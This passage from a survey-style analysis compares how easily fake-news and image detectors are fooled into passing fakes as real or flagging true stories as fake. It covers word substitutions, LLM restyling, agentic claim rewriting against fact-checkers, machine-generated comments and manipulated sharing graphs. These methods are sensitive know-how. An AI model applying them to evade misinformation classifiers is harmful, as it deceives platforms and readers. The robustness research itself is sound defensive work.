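The clearest gap between the two directions comes from an older experiment, in which Carlini and Farid attacked a detector of AI-generated images with full access to its parameters. They changed only the lowest bit of a pixel's colour value, a difference of one part in 255, which is invisible to the eye. When they changed about 1% of the pixels, roughly 500 in a 224-by-224 image, half of the fake images passed as real. They had to change just under 7% to get half of the real images flagged as fake. They found the gap somewhat surprising and did not explain it.

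Later work confirms that detectors are vulnerable more clearly than it confirms that one direction of attack is easier. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, found that newer detectors were still highly vulnerable, even after images went through the kind of processing social media applies, and they also fooled a commercial tool. Their results don't show which direction is easier. *Extending XReason* (2025) reports both directions for a classifier that looks for attacks in network traffic, and hiding something bad was again easier. Small changes made 66.8% of the samples labelled as attacks look normal, but only 13.4% of those labelled normal look like attacks. These percentages include samples that the classifier had labelled wrongly at the start, so they don't exactly measure how often the changes flipped its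 decision.

Class imbalance could produce such a gap. A classifier trained mostly on real stories learns that "real" is usually the right answer. If it is well calibrated, its logits differ from those of a classifier trained on equal numbers by roughly the logarithm of the ratio of fake to real training stories. Real stories were the majority in all three collections that Tong and colleagues used, and the shift would be about −0.61 for Weibo16, −0.34 for Weibo20 and −0.41 for RumourEval-19. These shifts reduce the margins of fake stories, so promotion should have been easier on all three collections, but it was easier only on Weibo16. Imbalance may still contribute, since it is strongest in Weibo16. It can't explain the result for pictures, because that detector's training set was half real and half fake.

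A second possibility is that one kind of story lies closer to the threshold. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors that judge a post partly by who shared it, using simulated attackers who had the accounts they controlled share more posts. Against one detector, 33% of the fake stories that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 passed as real after the attack, compared with 18% of other fakes, so being close to the threshold helps the attacker. In Carlini and Farid's image experiment, the detector flagged 5% of real pictures at the chosen threshold. A threshold that flagged fewer would have made the fakes even easier to pass as real and the real pictures harder to get flagged. Carlini and Farid didn't match the two groups by distance from the threshold, so some of the gap between 1% and 7% may come from where they put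 it.

Wang and colleagues also found that the easier attack can differ between collections of stories, even when the type of detector and the method of attack are the same. Against a graph convolutional network, a model that combines information from linked users and posts, their attack flipped 92% of fake stories and 31% of real ones in PolitiFact, a collection of mostly political stories. In GossipCop, it flipped 64% of fake stories and 89% of real ones. Against two other types of detector, promotion (passing fake stories as real) was easier on both collections, by 3 to 11 percentage points.

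The history of the attackers' accounts doesn't explain the reversal either. The most influential accounts they controlled had shared only real news, which may have favoured promotion. But on GossipCop those accounts, working alone against the same kind of network, flipped 85% of the real stories and 42% of the fakes.

### Erasing and adding signs of fakery

The remaining explanation is that detectors look for signs of fakery, which are easier to erase than to add. *Stay-Positive* (2025) describes an image detector that looks only for such signs. The method trains the detector to base its final calculation on features that make an image look more fake (those with positive weights) and to exclude features that make it look more real (those with negative weights), so an image without any signs of fakery counts as real.

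Such a design doesn't automatically favour promotion. If a classifier's logit starts at −2.20 and rises by 1.71 for each sign of fakery, a story with no signs scores 0.10 and a story with three scores 0.95, like the pair in the margin example. At a threshold of 0.5, the promoter has to remove two signs and the demoter has to add two, so promotion is easier only if a sign is easier to remove than to add. At 0.8, the promoter has to remove one and the demoter has to add three.

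That is plausible for pictures, where a small disturbance might break up a faint regular pattern that would take many coordinated changes to create. But Carlini and Farid found that the average change that fooled the detector was itself regular, aligned with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks that JPEG uses. They suspected that an artefact in the detector's training data explained this but hadn't confirmed it. If JPEG traces were more common in the real training pictures, the attack may have worked by adding a feature the detector associated with real pictures.

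An attacker who can only post comments can't directly erase signs of fakery. If a classifier added up those signs and ignored signs of reality, new comments could raise a story's fakeness score but never lower it. The attacker could then get real stories flagged as fake, but couldn't get fake ones passed as real. One of the classifiers that Le and colleagues attacked averages the comments instead, so harmless new comments can dilute suspicious old ones and help a fake story pass as real.

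The rewriting experiment by Tahmasebi and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on news. A neutral tone removes emotional language and a negative tone adds it. The researchers had expected real news to be more positive and fake news more negative. Only after the results contradicted this did they suggest that fake news often relies on emotional language of either kind. These are the flip rates for the Llama model:

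| Test set | New tone | Promotion flip rate | Demotion flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | neutral | 10 of 22 (45%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| PolitiFact | negative | 2 of 22 (9%) | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| GossipCop | neutral | 128 of 267 (48%) | 81 of 633 (13%) |
| GossipCop | negative | 34 of 267 (13%) | 299 of 633 (47%) |

Removing emotion worked best for passing fake stories as real, while adding emotion worked best for getting real stories flagged as fake. On PolitiFact, removing emotion succeeded more often, 45% against 29%, but the 45% is based on only 22 stories. On GossipCop, which is far larger, the two rates are practically equal. Adding emotion was also more likely to change the facts, so its success rates probably include some stories that were no longer true. At most, the Llama results suggest that removing signs of fake news without changing the facts is easier than adding them.

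Even this may not hold for other classifiers. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that current detectors tend to treat neutral articles as real, but their results for SheepDog, a classifier trained to resist changes in a publisher's style, show the opposite. On PolitiFact, neutral rewriting cut the share of real stories SheepDog labelled correctly from 91% to 69%, and raised the share of fakes it caught from 88% to 98%. On the neutral version of GossipCop, it labelled only 7% of real stories correctly. Perhaps it was reacting to traces of machine rewriting instead of tone. Either way, the same edit that hid fake stories from the Llama model got real stories flagged by SheepDog, so an attacker who didn't know which kind of classifier a platform used could easily cause the opposite error from the one they intended.

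## Attacks that rewrite the story itself

An attacker who controls a story's text can change a few words or characters, or rewrite the whole story in another style. Both can work because text-only classifiers rely on style, which an attacker can change without affecting whether the story is true.

### What text classifiers learn

Older experiments show that some classifiers depended little on the facts. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tested Fakebox, a detector that scored articles on their language. They took real articles that Fakebox had accepted and edited them by hand to make them false. Replacing one company with another throughout a story moved its score by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing who did what to whom didn't move the score at all, because the article still contained the same words.

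Fakebox also did badly on true articles that no attacker had altered. Leaving out the cases where it was unsure, it flagged 56% of the real articles as fake and passed 20% of the fake ones as real. Many of the wrongly flagged articles were not written in a journalistic style, and Zhou and colleagues thought they probably came from amateurs.

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, ran a similar test on classifiers built from BERT, a language model from 2018. They used a script to negate sentences by adding or removing "not", which should usually change the correct label. The classifiers changed their labels for 15.5% of the texts in one collection and 0.3% in another, although the classifier for the second collection was 98.8% accurate on unaltered articles. The script didn't always fully reverse the meaning, but that can hardly explain the 0.3%.

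Flores and Hao also deleted intensifying adverbs from fake statements, which changed fewer than 1% of the classifiers' labels. The classifiers evidently didn't depend on a few emphatic words. Any style cues they had learned were spread more widely through the text, so an attacker would have to find the particular words that mattered or change the style throughout.

### Changing a few words

BODEGA gives the broadest comparison of small edits. Its four tasks cover hyperpartisan news articles, sentences containing propaganda, claims paired with evidence, and Twitter threads that may start from a rumour. Przybyła and colleagues tested eight attack methods on each task against four classifiers: BiLSTM (a small network trained from scratch), BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, a Google language model from 2024.

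Six of the eight methods mainly replace words. They typically look for the words that affect the score most and try substitutes until the label changes. DeepWordBug alters characters instead. A reader may take the change for a typo, but it can turn an important word into one the classifier doesn't know. The last method paraphrases whole sentences. On hyperpartisan articles, the most effective word-replacing method, BERT-ATTACK, changed 90% of the labels on average, while DeepWordBug changed 33% by altering less than 1% of the characters.

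Przybyła and colleagues score each attempt from 0 to 1. An attempt gets 0 if the label stays the same. If the label changes, they multiply the edited text's similarity to the original in meaning by its similarity in spelling. They then average the scores over all the texts. BERT-ATTACK had a 90% success rate but scored only 0.56, because the edited articles differed somewhat from the originals.

The table gives the highest score that any method reached, first for the untargeted attack and then for the targeted one, which starts only from fake content the classifier had caught:

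| Classifier | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.44 |

Targeting made the attack harder against every classifier on fact checking, and against all but the smaller Gemma on hyperpartisan news. It made the attack much easier on rumours. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since BERT had the lowest targeted score on three of the four tasks.

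The untargeted set contains the same fakes that the classifier caught as the targeted set, plus true texts and texts that the classifier had already misjudged, so these pairs of numbers are not a comparison of promotion with demotion.

Some arithmetic can still recover part of the comparison. In fact checking, the share of false claims in the collection and BERT's accuracy suggest that about 48% of the texts were false claims that BERT had caught. No method scored above 0.41 on those, yet one averaged 0.53 over the whole set. On the remaining 52%, that method must have averaged at least

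(0.53 − 0.48 × 0.41) / 0.52 = 0.64

Most of that remainder consists of true claims that BERT had labelled correctly. So it was probably easier to get a true claim labelled as refuted than a false one labelled as supported. This may be because changing a single detail can stop a true claim from matching its evidence.

In the rumour task, by contrast, true threads were probably harder to get flagged than caught rumours were to pass as real. If a quarter of the threads were rumours that BiLSTM had caught, the method that scored 0.62 on them averaged at most 0.22 on the rest, since no method averaged more than 0.32 overall. The rest is a less pure sample of true texts than in fact checking, because BiLSTM made many more mistakes on rumours than BERT did in fact checking.

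Demotion in fact checking was harder than the scores suggest if many of the successful untargeted rewrites changed the claim's meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring rewrites for each task from BERT-ATTACK's untargeted attack on BiLSTM. Across the tasks, 82.5% preserved the original meaning well enough, but five of the 20 in fact checking and eight of the 20 for rumours did not. One changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987 while the evidence still gave 1986, which made a true claim false and "refuted" the correct label.

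Earlier work often left out true statements. In *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used similar word and character edits, but only to get false statements labelled true.

### A stronger search for words

A more thorough search changes more labels but can damage the meaning more. BeamAttack considers several partly edited versions of a text at once, while most older methods commit to one change at a time. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended it to delete words as well. They tested it on BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth on COVID-19 misinformation, against BiLSTM, BERT and a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) that its developers had trained to resist attacks.

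BeamAttack changed about 97% of the labels overall. On hyperpartisan news it succeeded every time against all three classifiers, after changing an average of 4.8% of the words. Its success rates were lowest on rumours, at 80% against BERT and 87% against the hardened RoBERTa. The attack was untargeted, so it covered both true and fake texts, but Fazla and colleagues pool the results and don't give a separate rate for either direction.

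Human reviewers were much less impressed, judging that only 7% of the rewrites in their sample kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, which is useless to a hoaxer. The sample came entirely from fact checking, and 96% of it from attacks on the hardened RoBERTa, which required more drastic edits on several tasks. Rewrites for the other tasks may have kept their meaning more often.

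### Changing the style of the whole story

A language model can avoid clumsy substitutions by rewriting the entire article. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 restyle fake stories as mainstream reporting and real stories as tabloid writing. A classifier that relies on style would tend to pass the fake stories as real and flag the real ones as fake.

They measured the damage in F1, which for each label combines the share of stories given that label that deserved it with the share of deserving stories that received it. Averaged over the two labels, 100 is perfect and about 50 is what guessing would achieve on their test sets, which were half real and half fake. These are the drops in F1, in points:

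| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND (text only) | 12.2 | 4.3 | 19.2 |
| SAFE (text only) | 8.7 | 2.9 | 13.1 |
| SentGCN | 13.8 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| DualEmo | 15.3 | 5.9 | 25.0 |
| BERT | 12.7 | 5.5 | 24.6 |
| RoBERTa | 11.2 | 3.1 | 29.7 |
| DeBERTa | 11.7 | 2.9 | 30.3 |
| UDA | 10.1 | 4.5 | 20.7 |
| PET | 11.0 | 3.1 | 31.1 |
| KPT | 13.3 | 2.6 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.5 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
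| InstructGPT | 20.7 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 29.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |

The last three are language models that classified the stories without any training on these collections. Their performance dropped the most on PolitiFact and GossipCop, so their general knowledge didn't stop them from relying on style. All three date from 2023 or earlier, but the newer Llama-3.1 also changed many labels when Tahmasebi and colleagues altered only the tone.

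Most of the trained classifiers had their largest drops on LUN, a collection whose fake stories are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Wu and colleagues argue that these have such distinctive styles that a classifier trained on them relies heavily on style. RoBERTa fell from 82 to 52, close to guessing. LLaMA2-13B fell to 33, so it got most stories wrong.

F1 pools the two labels, but another part of the experiment gives a clue about direction. Wu and colleagues repeated the attack with two mainstream outlets and two tabloids as models for the style, in every combination. RoBERTa's F1 scores on LUN were:

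| | Fakes in the style of mainstream outlet A | Fakes in the style of mainstream outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| **Real stories in the style of tabloid A** | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| **Real stories in the style of tabloid B** | 68.3 | 69.5 |

Within each column the fake stories are identical, so the 16-point gap must come from the real ones. Real stories make up half the test set, so if F1 moved roughly in step with accuracy, about three in ten of them got the right label in one tabloid's style and the wrong label in the other's. A large part of the damage therefore came from real stories being flagged as fake. The two mainstream styles may have hidden fake stories equally well, so the small gap between columns doesn't mean that few of them passed as real.

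Tabloid style may also add exaggeration, so some of the restyled real stories may no longer have been true, as with the negative rewrites by Tahmasebi and colleagues.

### Rewriting claims for systems that look up evidence

A system that searches for evidence should be less affected by style, because it can compare a claim with what other sources report. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short political claims. One language model agent rewrote a claim, and another revised the rewriting strategy after each failure. The agents received only the label, true or false, and had ten attempts per claim. This is much closer to an outsider's position than the setup in BODEGA, which allowed unlimited attempts and provided scores.

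The attack succeeded for 40% of claims against Verifact, 30% against a system called ICL and 20% against Perplexity's Sonar, all of which search the web. It succeeded for 97% against ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords and often found no evidence for a reworded claim. Older word-level attacks never succeeded for more than 4% of claims against the three newer systems, but they had to use a surrogate model because they need scores that the real systems don't provide. The agents' rewriting did better even without the revised strategies, succeeding for 15% to 36% of claims.

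Bethany and colleagues attacked both true and false claims but report only a single pooled rate for each system. About 425 of the 500 claims were false and only 75 were true. Before the attack, Perplexity labelled 86% of all the claims correctly, but its accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims averaged just 66%. These figures imply that it got about 95% of the false claims right but only 38% of the true ones, or roughly 28 of 75.

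The success rates appear to count only claims that a system had labelled correctly. For Perplexity, that means about 86 successes out of 431 claims. At most 28 of these successes could have been demotions, so at least 58 were promotions. Its promotion flip rate must therefore be between about 14% and 21%, but its demotion flip rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

By the same calculation, Verifact and ICL also labelled more than 60% of the true claims false before any attack. This may be partly because half-true statements count as true in the data. Still, the ordinary error rate of these systems was a bigger problem than the attack for anyone making an accurate claim.

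The successful rewrites were longer, harder to read and more hedged than the originals. In a promotion attack, hedging may make the label "true" less mistaken, because a false claim that something happened is more defensible when the rewrite says only that it reportedly happened. Bethany and colleagues required every rewrite to pass two automatic measures of similarity and a check by GPT-4o, but people didn't review the successful ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also wrote the attacks, so success rates may differ when both the attacks and the classifiers use current models.

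### Who could rewrite a true story

In these experiments the researchers could edit any text they liked. Someone who wants a newspaper's accurate report flagged usually can't edit it, but a hostile site could post a copy rewritten in tabloid style, and a classifier might flag the copy. The newspaper's own version would keep its label unless the platform applied the copy's label to similar articles or counted it against everyone reporting the same story. None of these experiments tests whether flagging a copy would affect the original.

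An aggregator, a site that collects and rewrites other outlets' news, could also get a real story flagged as fake by accident if it makes the headline more dramatic to attract readers.

An honest editor, by contrast, can change the original. Many editors could now use a language model to shorten, translate or tidy up an accurate report. If a classifier treats signs of machine writing as signs of fakery, the editor unintentionally carries out a demotion attack on the newspaper's own story.

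### Bias against machine-written true news

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found this bias. They trained ten classifiers on real news written by people, fake news written by people and fake news written by ChatGPT. The classifiers caught 98% to 100% of the machine-written fakes. They caught only 56% to 78% of the human-written fakes in a collection based on GossipCop, and 30% to 68% in one based on PolitiFact. The classifiers also did much worse on real news paraphrased by ChatGPT than on the human-written originals.

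This is unsurprising, because every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so machine writing perfectly predicted that an article was fake. A platform could make the same mistake if it trained on machine-written hoaxes but not on journalism that editors had polished with a language model. Adding paraphrased real news to the training data reduced the bias.

Classifiers with different training can make the opposite error. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) reports that methods designed for human-written fake news do significantly worse on machine-written fakes. The two findings are compatible if those methods had seen few or no machine-written fakes in training. In that case, machine rewriting might help a false story get past one classifier but make another more likely to flag it.

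In the 2026 results from Tahmasebi and colleagues, Llama-3.1 wrongly flagged 159 of the 792 real GossipCop stories in their original form and 162 after the neutral rewriting. The rewriting changed which stories it flagged but hardly changed the total, so this detector showed no general bias against machine-written true news.

SheepDog, which Wu and colleagues developed, did the opposite, flagging nearly all of the neutral real stories. Its training data can't explain this the way Su and colleagues' data explain their result, because SheepDog was trained on machine-written versions of both real and fake articles. It also did far better in Wu and colleagues' own tests, where its F1 on restyled GossipCop stories was about 74, which would be impossible if it had flagged nearly every real story. The two teams asked for different styles and may have used different rewriting models, and either could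 explain the different results.

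## Attacks through comments and sharing by people who do not control the story

If a classifier uses comments or shares as input, someone who can't edit a story can still change its label by commenting on it or sharing it. They can get a fake story passed as real or a real one flagged as fake.

### Why classifiers use comments and shares

A hoaxer can copy the style of a serious newspaper but has less control over who comments on a story or shares it. Comments can add information that the article leaves out. A reader may recognise an old photograph or point out that a quoted official doesn't exist, and a classifier trained on many comment threads can learn which reactions tend to follow false stories. Shares are also useful because fake and real stories tend to circulate among different accounts. Wang and colleagues explain that people prefer news that fits their views and that bots and other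 fraudulent accounts help to spread hoaxes.

The attacker can be one of the people who respond, though. A simple model shows how much that could matter. Suppose a classifier gives each comment a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and labels the story fake if the average is at least t. The story has n comments that average m, and an attacker adds k comments that each score s. The average becomes

(nm + ks) / (n + k)

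To promote a fake story, the attacker has to bring the average below t, which takes

k > n(m − t) / (t − s)

To demote a real story, the attacker has to raise it to t or more, which takes

k ≥ n(t − m) / (s − t)

Here are some invented cases with t = 0.5:

| Attack | Average before | Score of each added comment | Comments needed if the story has 8 | Comments needed if it has 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
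| Promote a fake story | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7 | 601 |
| Demote a real story | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6 | 600 |
| Demote a real story with milder comments | 0.2 | 0.6 | 24 | 2,400 |

A new story with few comments is much easier to attack than an old one with hundreds. Whether it is easier to pass a false story as real or to get a real story flagged as fake depends partly on how extreme the attacker's comments can be before a moderator removes them. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that averages over the accounts sharing a story. Actual classifiers average long lists of numbers instead of single scores, and most combine the result with the article's text, so the formulas give only the general pattern.

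### Comments written by a program

MALCOM, the comment generator that Le and colleagues trained with the attack loss, also has a style check that keeps its comments realistic and relevant to the headline. Without the check, the generator tended to repeat the same few words. When the attacker had full access to the classifier, the check lowered the promotion score slightly, from 98.6% to 98.1% on GossipCop and from 100% to 96.6% on PHEME. The drop was larger against dEFEND, a classifier that the attacker couldn't inspect, with the score on PHEME falling from 86.5% to 76.0%.

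The GossipCop data contained 4,792 stories and 116,308 comments. PHEME, a collection of Twitter discussions about nine breaking news events, contained 5,476 items and 52,612 comments. Its labels separate rumours from non-rumours, and a rumour can turn out to be true. A successful promotion attack on PHEME therefore makes a rumour look like ordinary news, which isn't quite the same as making a false story look real.

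Le and colleagues also tested demotion, again with full access to the classifier, and succeeded about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME. In one example, the classifier had correctly labelled a story that The Guardian posted on Twitter in June 2018 as real. Adding one comment, a vague remark about somebody being a conservative, changed the label to fake. The comment didn't dispute anything in the story, so it probably wouldn't have made a human reader doubt it.

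The promotion scores aren't flip rates, because they also count true stories that the classifier already labelled real. Without any attack, the score was already between 42% and 65%, depending on the classifier and the collection. If b is the score without an attack and a is the score with one, a rough flip rate is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

This assumes that both scores cover the same articles and that the classifier labelled all of them correctly at first. For the attack with full access, it gives 97% on GossipCop and 93% on PHEME. The correction matters more when the attacker can't inspect the classifier and has to rely on a surrogate. Each cell below gives the score without an attack, the score with MALCOM and, in bold, the estimated promotion flip rate:

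| Classifier | How it uses comments | GossipCop | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | processes each one, then averages | 50%, 94%, **88%** | 50%, 89%, **79%** |
| Recurrent network | processes them in order | 51%, 96%, **92%** | 51%, 89%, **78%** |
| CSI (modified) | processes them in order and ignores the article | 52%, 91%, **82%** | 61%, 89%, **72%** |
| TextCNN | averages them, then processes the average | 55%, 88%, **73%** | 54%, 89%, **76%** |
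| dEFEND | relates them to the article's content | 65%, 91%, **75%** | 54%, 76%, **47%** |

The attack on dEFEND looks much weaker after the correction. The comments apparently flipped fewer than half of the rumours that dEFEND had caught, even though the attack's score of 76% on PHEME seems close to the others.

All of these black-box results are for promotion. For demotion, Le and colleagues give only the white-box results of about 92% and 95%. They write in the abstract that MALCOM made five classifiers output "fake" 93.5% of the time on average, but 93.5% is exactly the average of those two results, which came from attacks on a classifier whose parameters the attacker had.

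If Le and colleagues measured demotion the same way as promotion, the correction lowers the demotion rate to about 81% on GossipCop and 91% on PHEME. Promotion would then be easier by about 16 points on GossipCop, rather than the six in the raw scores. If they tested demotion only on real stories, the original 92% and 95% are already flip rates and need no correction.

Conditions in these tests favoured the attacker. The target articles had no comments when the attack began, so the only comments the classifier received were MALCOM's. Those comments were the entire input for the modified CSI, which ignores the article. The classifiers were also weak. CSI was right about 61% of the time on PHEME, while a program that called everything a non-rumour would have been right about 64%.

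MALCOM also worked on stories that already had comments, but it had to add more of its own. In tests on GossipCop with up to 20 existing comments, it kept a score of at least 80% when it added 40% as many, such as eight to a story with 20. This is consistent with averaging, where an attacker needs more comments when a story already has more.

When Le and colleagues showed participants individual comments, 61% of 46 responses correctly identified one generated by MALCOM. This wasn't significantly better than guessing, but with so few responses, a real ability to spot them could easily have gone undetected.

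### Real comments from other stories

An attacker can also reuse existing comments instead of generating new ones. Le and colleagues compared MALCOM with a simple method called CopyCat, which picks a random comment from a related article that already has the target label. After the same correction, CopyCat's estimated promotion flip rates range from 22% to 55% across the five hidden classifiers and two collections. CopyCat was less effective than MALCOM, but it didn't search for comments that would change the score.

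Choosing the comment more carefully makes this kind of attack stronger. Koren, Underwood and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, added just one real comment to each target article. They first measured how much each comment influenced the classifier's score for the article where it originally appeared:

influence = score with only that comment − score with no comments

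A comment has negative influence if it made its own article look less fake. The attack selected from negative-influence comments on real stories to promote a fake story, and from positive-influence comments on fake stories to demote a real one. Some of the selected comments were on the target's topic, while others were generic enough to fit almost any story.

Koren and colleagues counted only articles that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, and they defined promotion and demotion separately. Their measure is therefore closer to a flip rate than MALCOM's is. Either kind of comment matched or beat both CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all their tests. This was also true when they chose comments with a surrogate, although they assumed the attacker had the same data as the defender.

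On-topic comments were particularly effective for promotion. This may be because ordinary discussion of a subject makes a hoax resemble normal news, while a comment expressing disbelief can raise suspicion without mentioning the subject. Koren and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The attack also worked better on articles with no comments, which Koren and colleagues attribute to the classifiers' lower accuracy on those articles. TextCNN, the least accurate of the three classifiers at 69%, was the easiest to fool. But accuracy didn't fully predict robustness. RoBERTa and dEFEND were both right more than 80% of the time, yet dEFEND, which its developers designed to detect fake news, was harder to fool.

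Koren and colleagues prefer real comments because, they write, a program can identify generated ones with 99% accuracy. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, an earlier account of a similar attack, describes borrowed comments as "indistinguishable from the rest". Borrowed comments do match the others in style, but a platform could still search for the same comment under two different articles. An attacker could reword each comment to avoid exact copies, but if a program does the rewording, the results may have a recognisable style of their own.

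Language models have made it less important whether an attacker generates comments or borrows them. Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, used SHAP to find words that pushed a classifier towards "fake" or "real". SHAP estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, which is meant to help people understand a classifier's decisions but can also show an attacker what to exploit. A language model then wrote comments that fitted the article and used the words SHAP had found. Against dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa, the attack was competitive with MALCOM and the methods that borrow comments, and it achieved higher success rates.

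### Comments that argue for the wrong label

MALCOM and the attack by Ahmed and Spezzano both use a classifier to decide what a comment should contain. Tong and colleagues instead had three language models of different sizes write comments intended to mislead people about whether a story was true, without using any classifier's output.

Some of the misleading comments distorted facts, others used faulty logic and the rest appealed to emotion. For a real announcement that a local health bureau had found no new cases of a respiratory illness, the examples included an invented report of 47 cases, an argument that people wouldn't still need masks if the announcement were true, and a rumour about hidden deaths. To promote a false appeal to find a missing relative after an earthquake, one comment praised its specific details and asked people to share it. Two graduate students judged 540 of the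 comments and found about 91% to be relevant, natural and typical of the intended kind of deception.

The comments reduced the performance of every classifier. These are the F1 scores before and after the attack, where 1 is perfect:

| Classifier | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.41 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.90 → 0.37 | 0.87 → 0.44 | 0.63 → 0.38 |
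| GenFEND | 0.92 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| L-Defense | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.86 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.34 |
| ARG | 0.88 → 0.62 | 0.81 → 0.58 | 0.71 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.83 → 0.28 | 0.82 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.34 |

Qwen2.5-32B is a general language model from 2024 that Tong and colleagues didn't train for this task. Its score of 0.28 on Weibo16 is well below random guessing, which suggests that its answers often followed the comments' view of the story. Part of this drop may come from the randomness with which language models normally choose their words. When Tong and colleagues removed that randomness, Qwen's score under attack still fell from 0.81, but to 0.50 instead of 0.28, which is not far worse than guessing.

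In tests that varied the number and kind of comments, emotional comments changed an average of 28% of correct labels, compared with 24% for comments with faulty logic and 21% for those that distorted facts. Across the three kinds, the average rose from 14.5% with no malicious comments to 28.7% with three. Labels shouldn't change when no comments are added, so about half of the 28.7% seems to come from something other than the attack.

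Tong and colleagues report the two directions separately only for GenFEND. Promotion was 11.5 points easier on Weibo16 and demotion was 7.4 points easier on Weibo20, but both gaps are smaller than two standard errors, so either could be due to chance. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from testing so few stories, would be about 7.5 points for the Weibo16 gap and 5.6 for the Weibo20 gap even if GenFEND had labelled every test story correctly before the attack.

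These comments are also meant to persuade people, so they may affect readers even if a platform's classifier doesn't use comments. An attacker could therefore post them without knowing whether it does.

Some comments on news sites are probably already machine-written. *XDAC* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5.24 million comments posted between January 2023 and August 2024 on Naver, a large Korean news platform, and identified 27,029 as potentially written by a language model, or about one in 200. Some of these are likely to be mistakes, because wrongly flagging 0.2% of human comments would produce more than 10,000 false flags. The count also doesn't show why anyone posted the comments, and people may use a language model only to tidy up their writing.

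### How a sharing graph judges a story

Some classifiers use a graph of who shared what. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, each Twitter account and each news post is a point in the graph, and a link means that the account shared the post. Each point starts with a list of numbers that summarises either the text of the news or the account's past posts. A graph neural network then updates each point's numbers by mixing in those of the points linked to it. After one round, a post's numbers reflect the accounts that shared it, and after two rounds they also reflect what else those accounts shared.

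An outsider can use this in two ways. In a direct attack, accounts the attacker controls share the target post. In an indirect attack, accounts that have already shared the target post share other posts. For example, if accounts that shared a newspaper's accurate report later share hoaxes, the classifier may rate the report as more likely to be fake. Nothing on or under the report itself has changed, so the newspaper would have no obvious way to notice.

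The distinction matters for demotion because sharing a true story directly also brings it more readers, which the attacker presumably doesn't want. An attacker promoting a false story benefits from extra readers.

Wang and colleagues focused on indirect attacks and simulated three kinds of accounts. Bots had previously shared only one post. Cyborgs, which were partly automated, had shared more than ten. Crowd workers, representing real people paid to take part, had shared more than 20 posts, all of them real news. A program learned by trial and error which new shares would make the classifier wrong. It had access to the whole graph and the classifier's network type, but not its parameters.

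The attacks needed few shares compared with the number already in the graphs. The PolitiFact graph had 581 posts and more than a million shares, and the attacker controlled 170 accounts that could add at most 350 shares, or about 0.03% of the total. The GossipCop graph had about three million shares, and the attacker's 1,600 accounts could add at most 3,000, or 0.1%.

### Why the easier direction reversed

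The easier direction differed between PolitiFact and GossipCop only against the graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the three types that Wang and colleagues tested. The table gives the share of target posts with the wrong label after each attack:

| Attack on the GCN | PolitiFact, fake posts | PolitiFact, real posts | GossipCop, fake posts | GossipCop, real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares by existing accounts | 45% | 33% | 28% | 22% |
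| Random shares by new accounts | 48% | 38% | 32% | 23% |
| Bots only | 82% | 7% | 45% | 80% |
| Cyborgs only | 91% | 13% | 52% | 83% |
| Crowd workers only | 86% | 13% | 42% | 85% |
| All three kinds together | 92% | 31% | 64% | 89% |

These figures include posts that the classifier already had wrong before the attack, so they don't show exactly how often the attack changed its answer. The GCN was correct on about 87% of PolitiFact posts and 83% of GossipCop posts, so earlier mistakes can't account for most of the difference.

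The learned attack succeeded on 31% of real PolitiFact posts, which is no better than random sharing, which made the GCN mislabel 33% to 38% of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the random attacks shared the target posts directly. Still, the low figure seems to reflect the program's poor search as much as any strength of the classifier. On GossipCop, the program did far better than random sharing in both directions.

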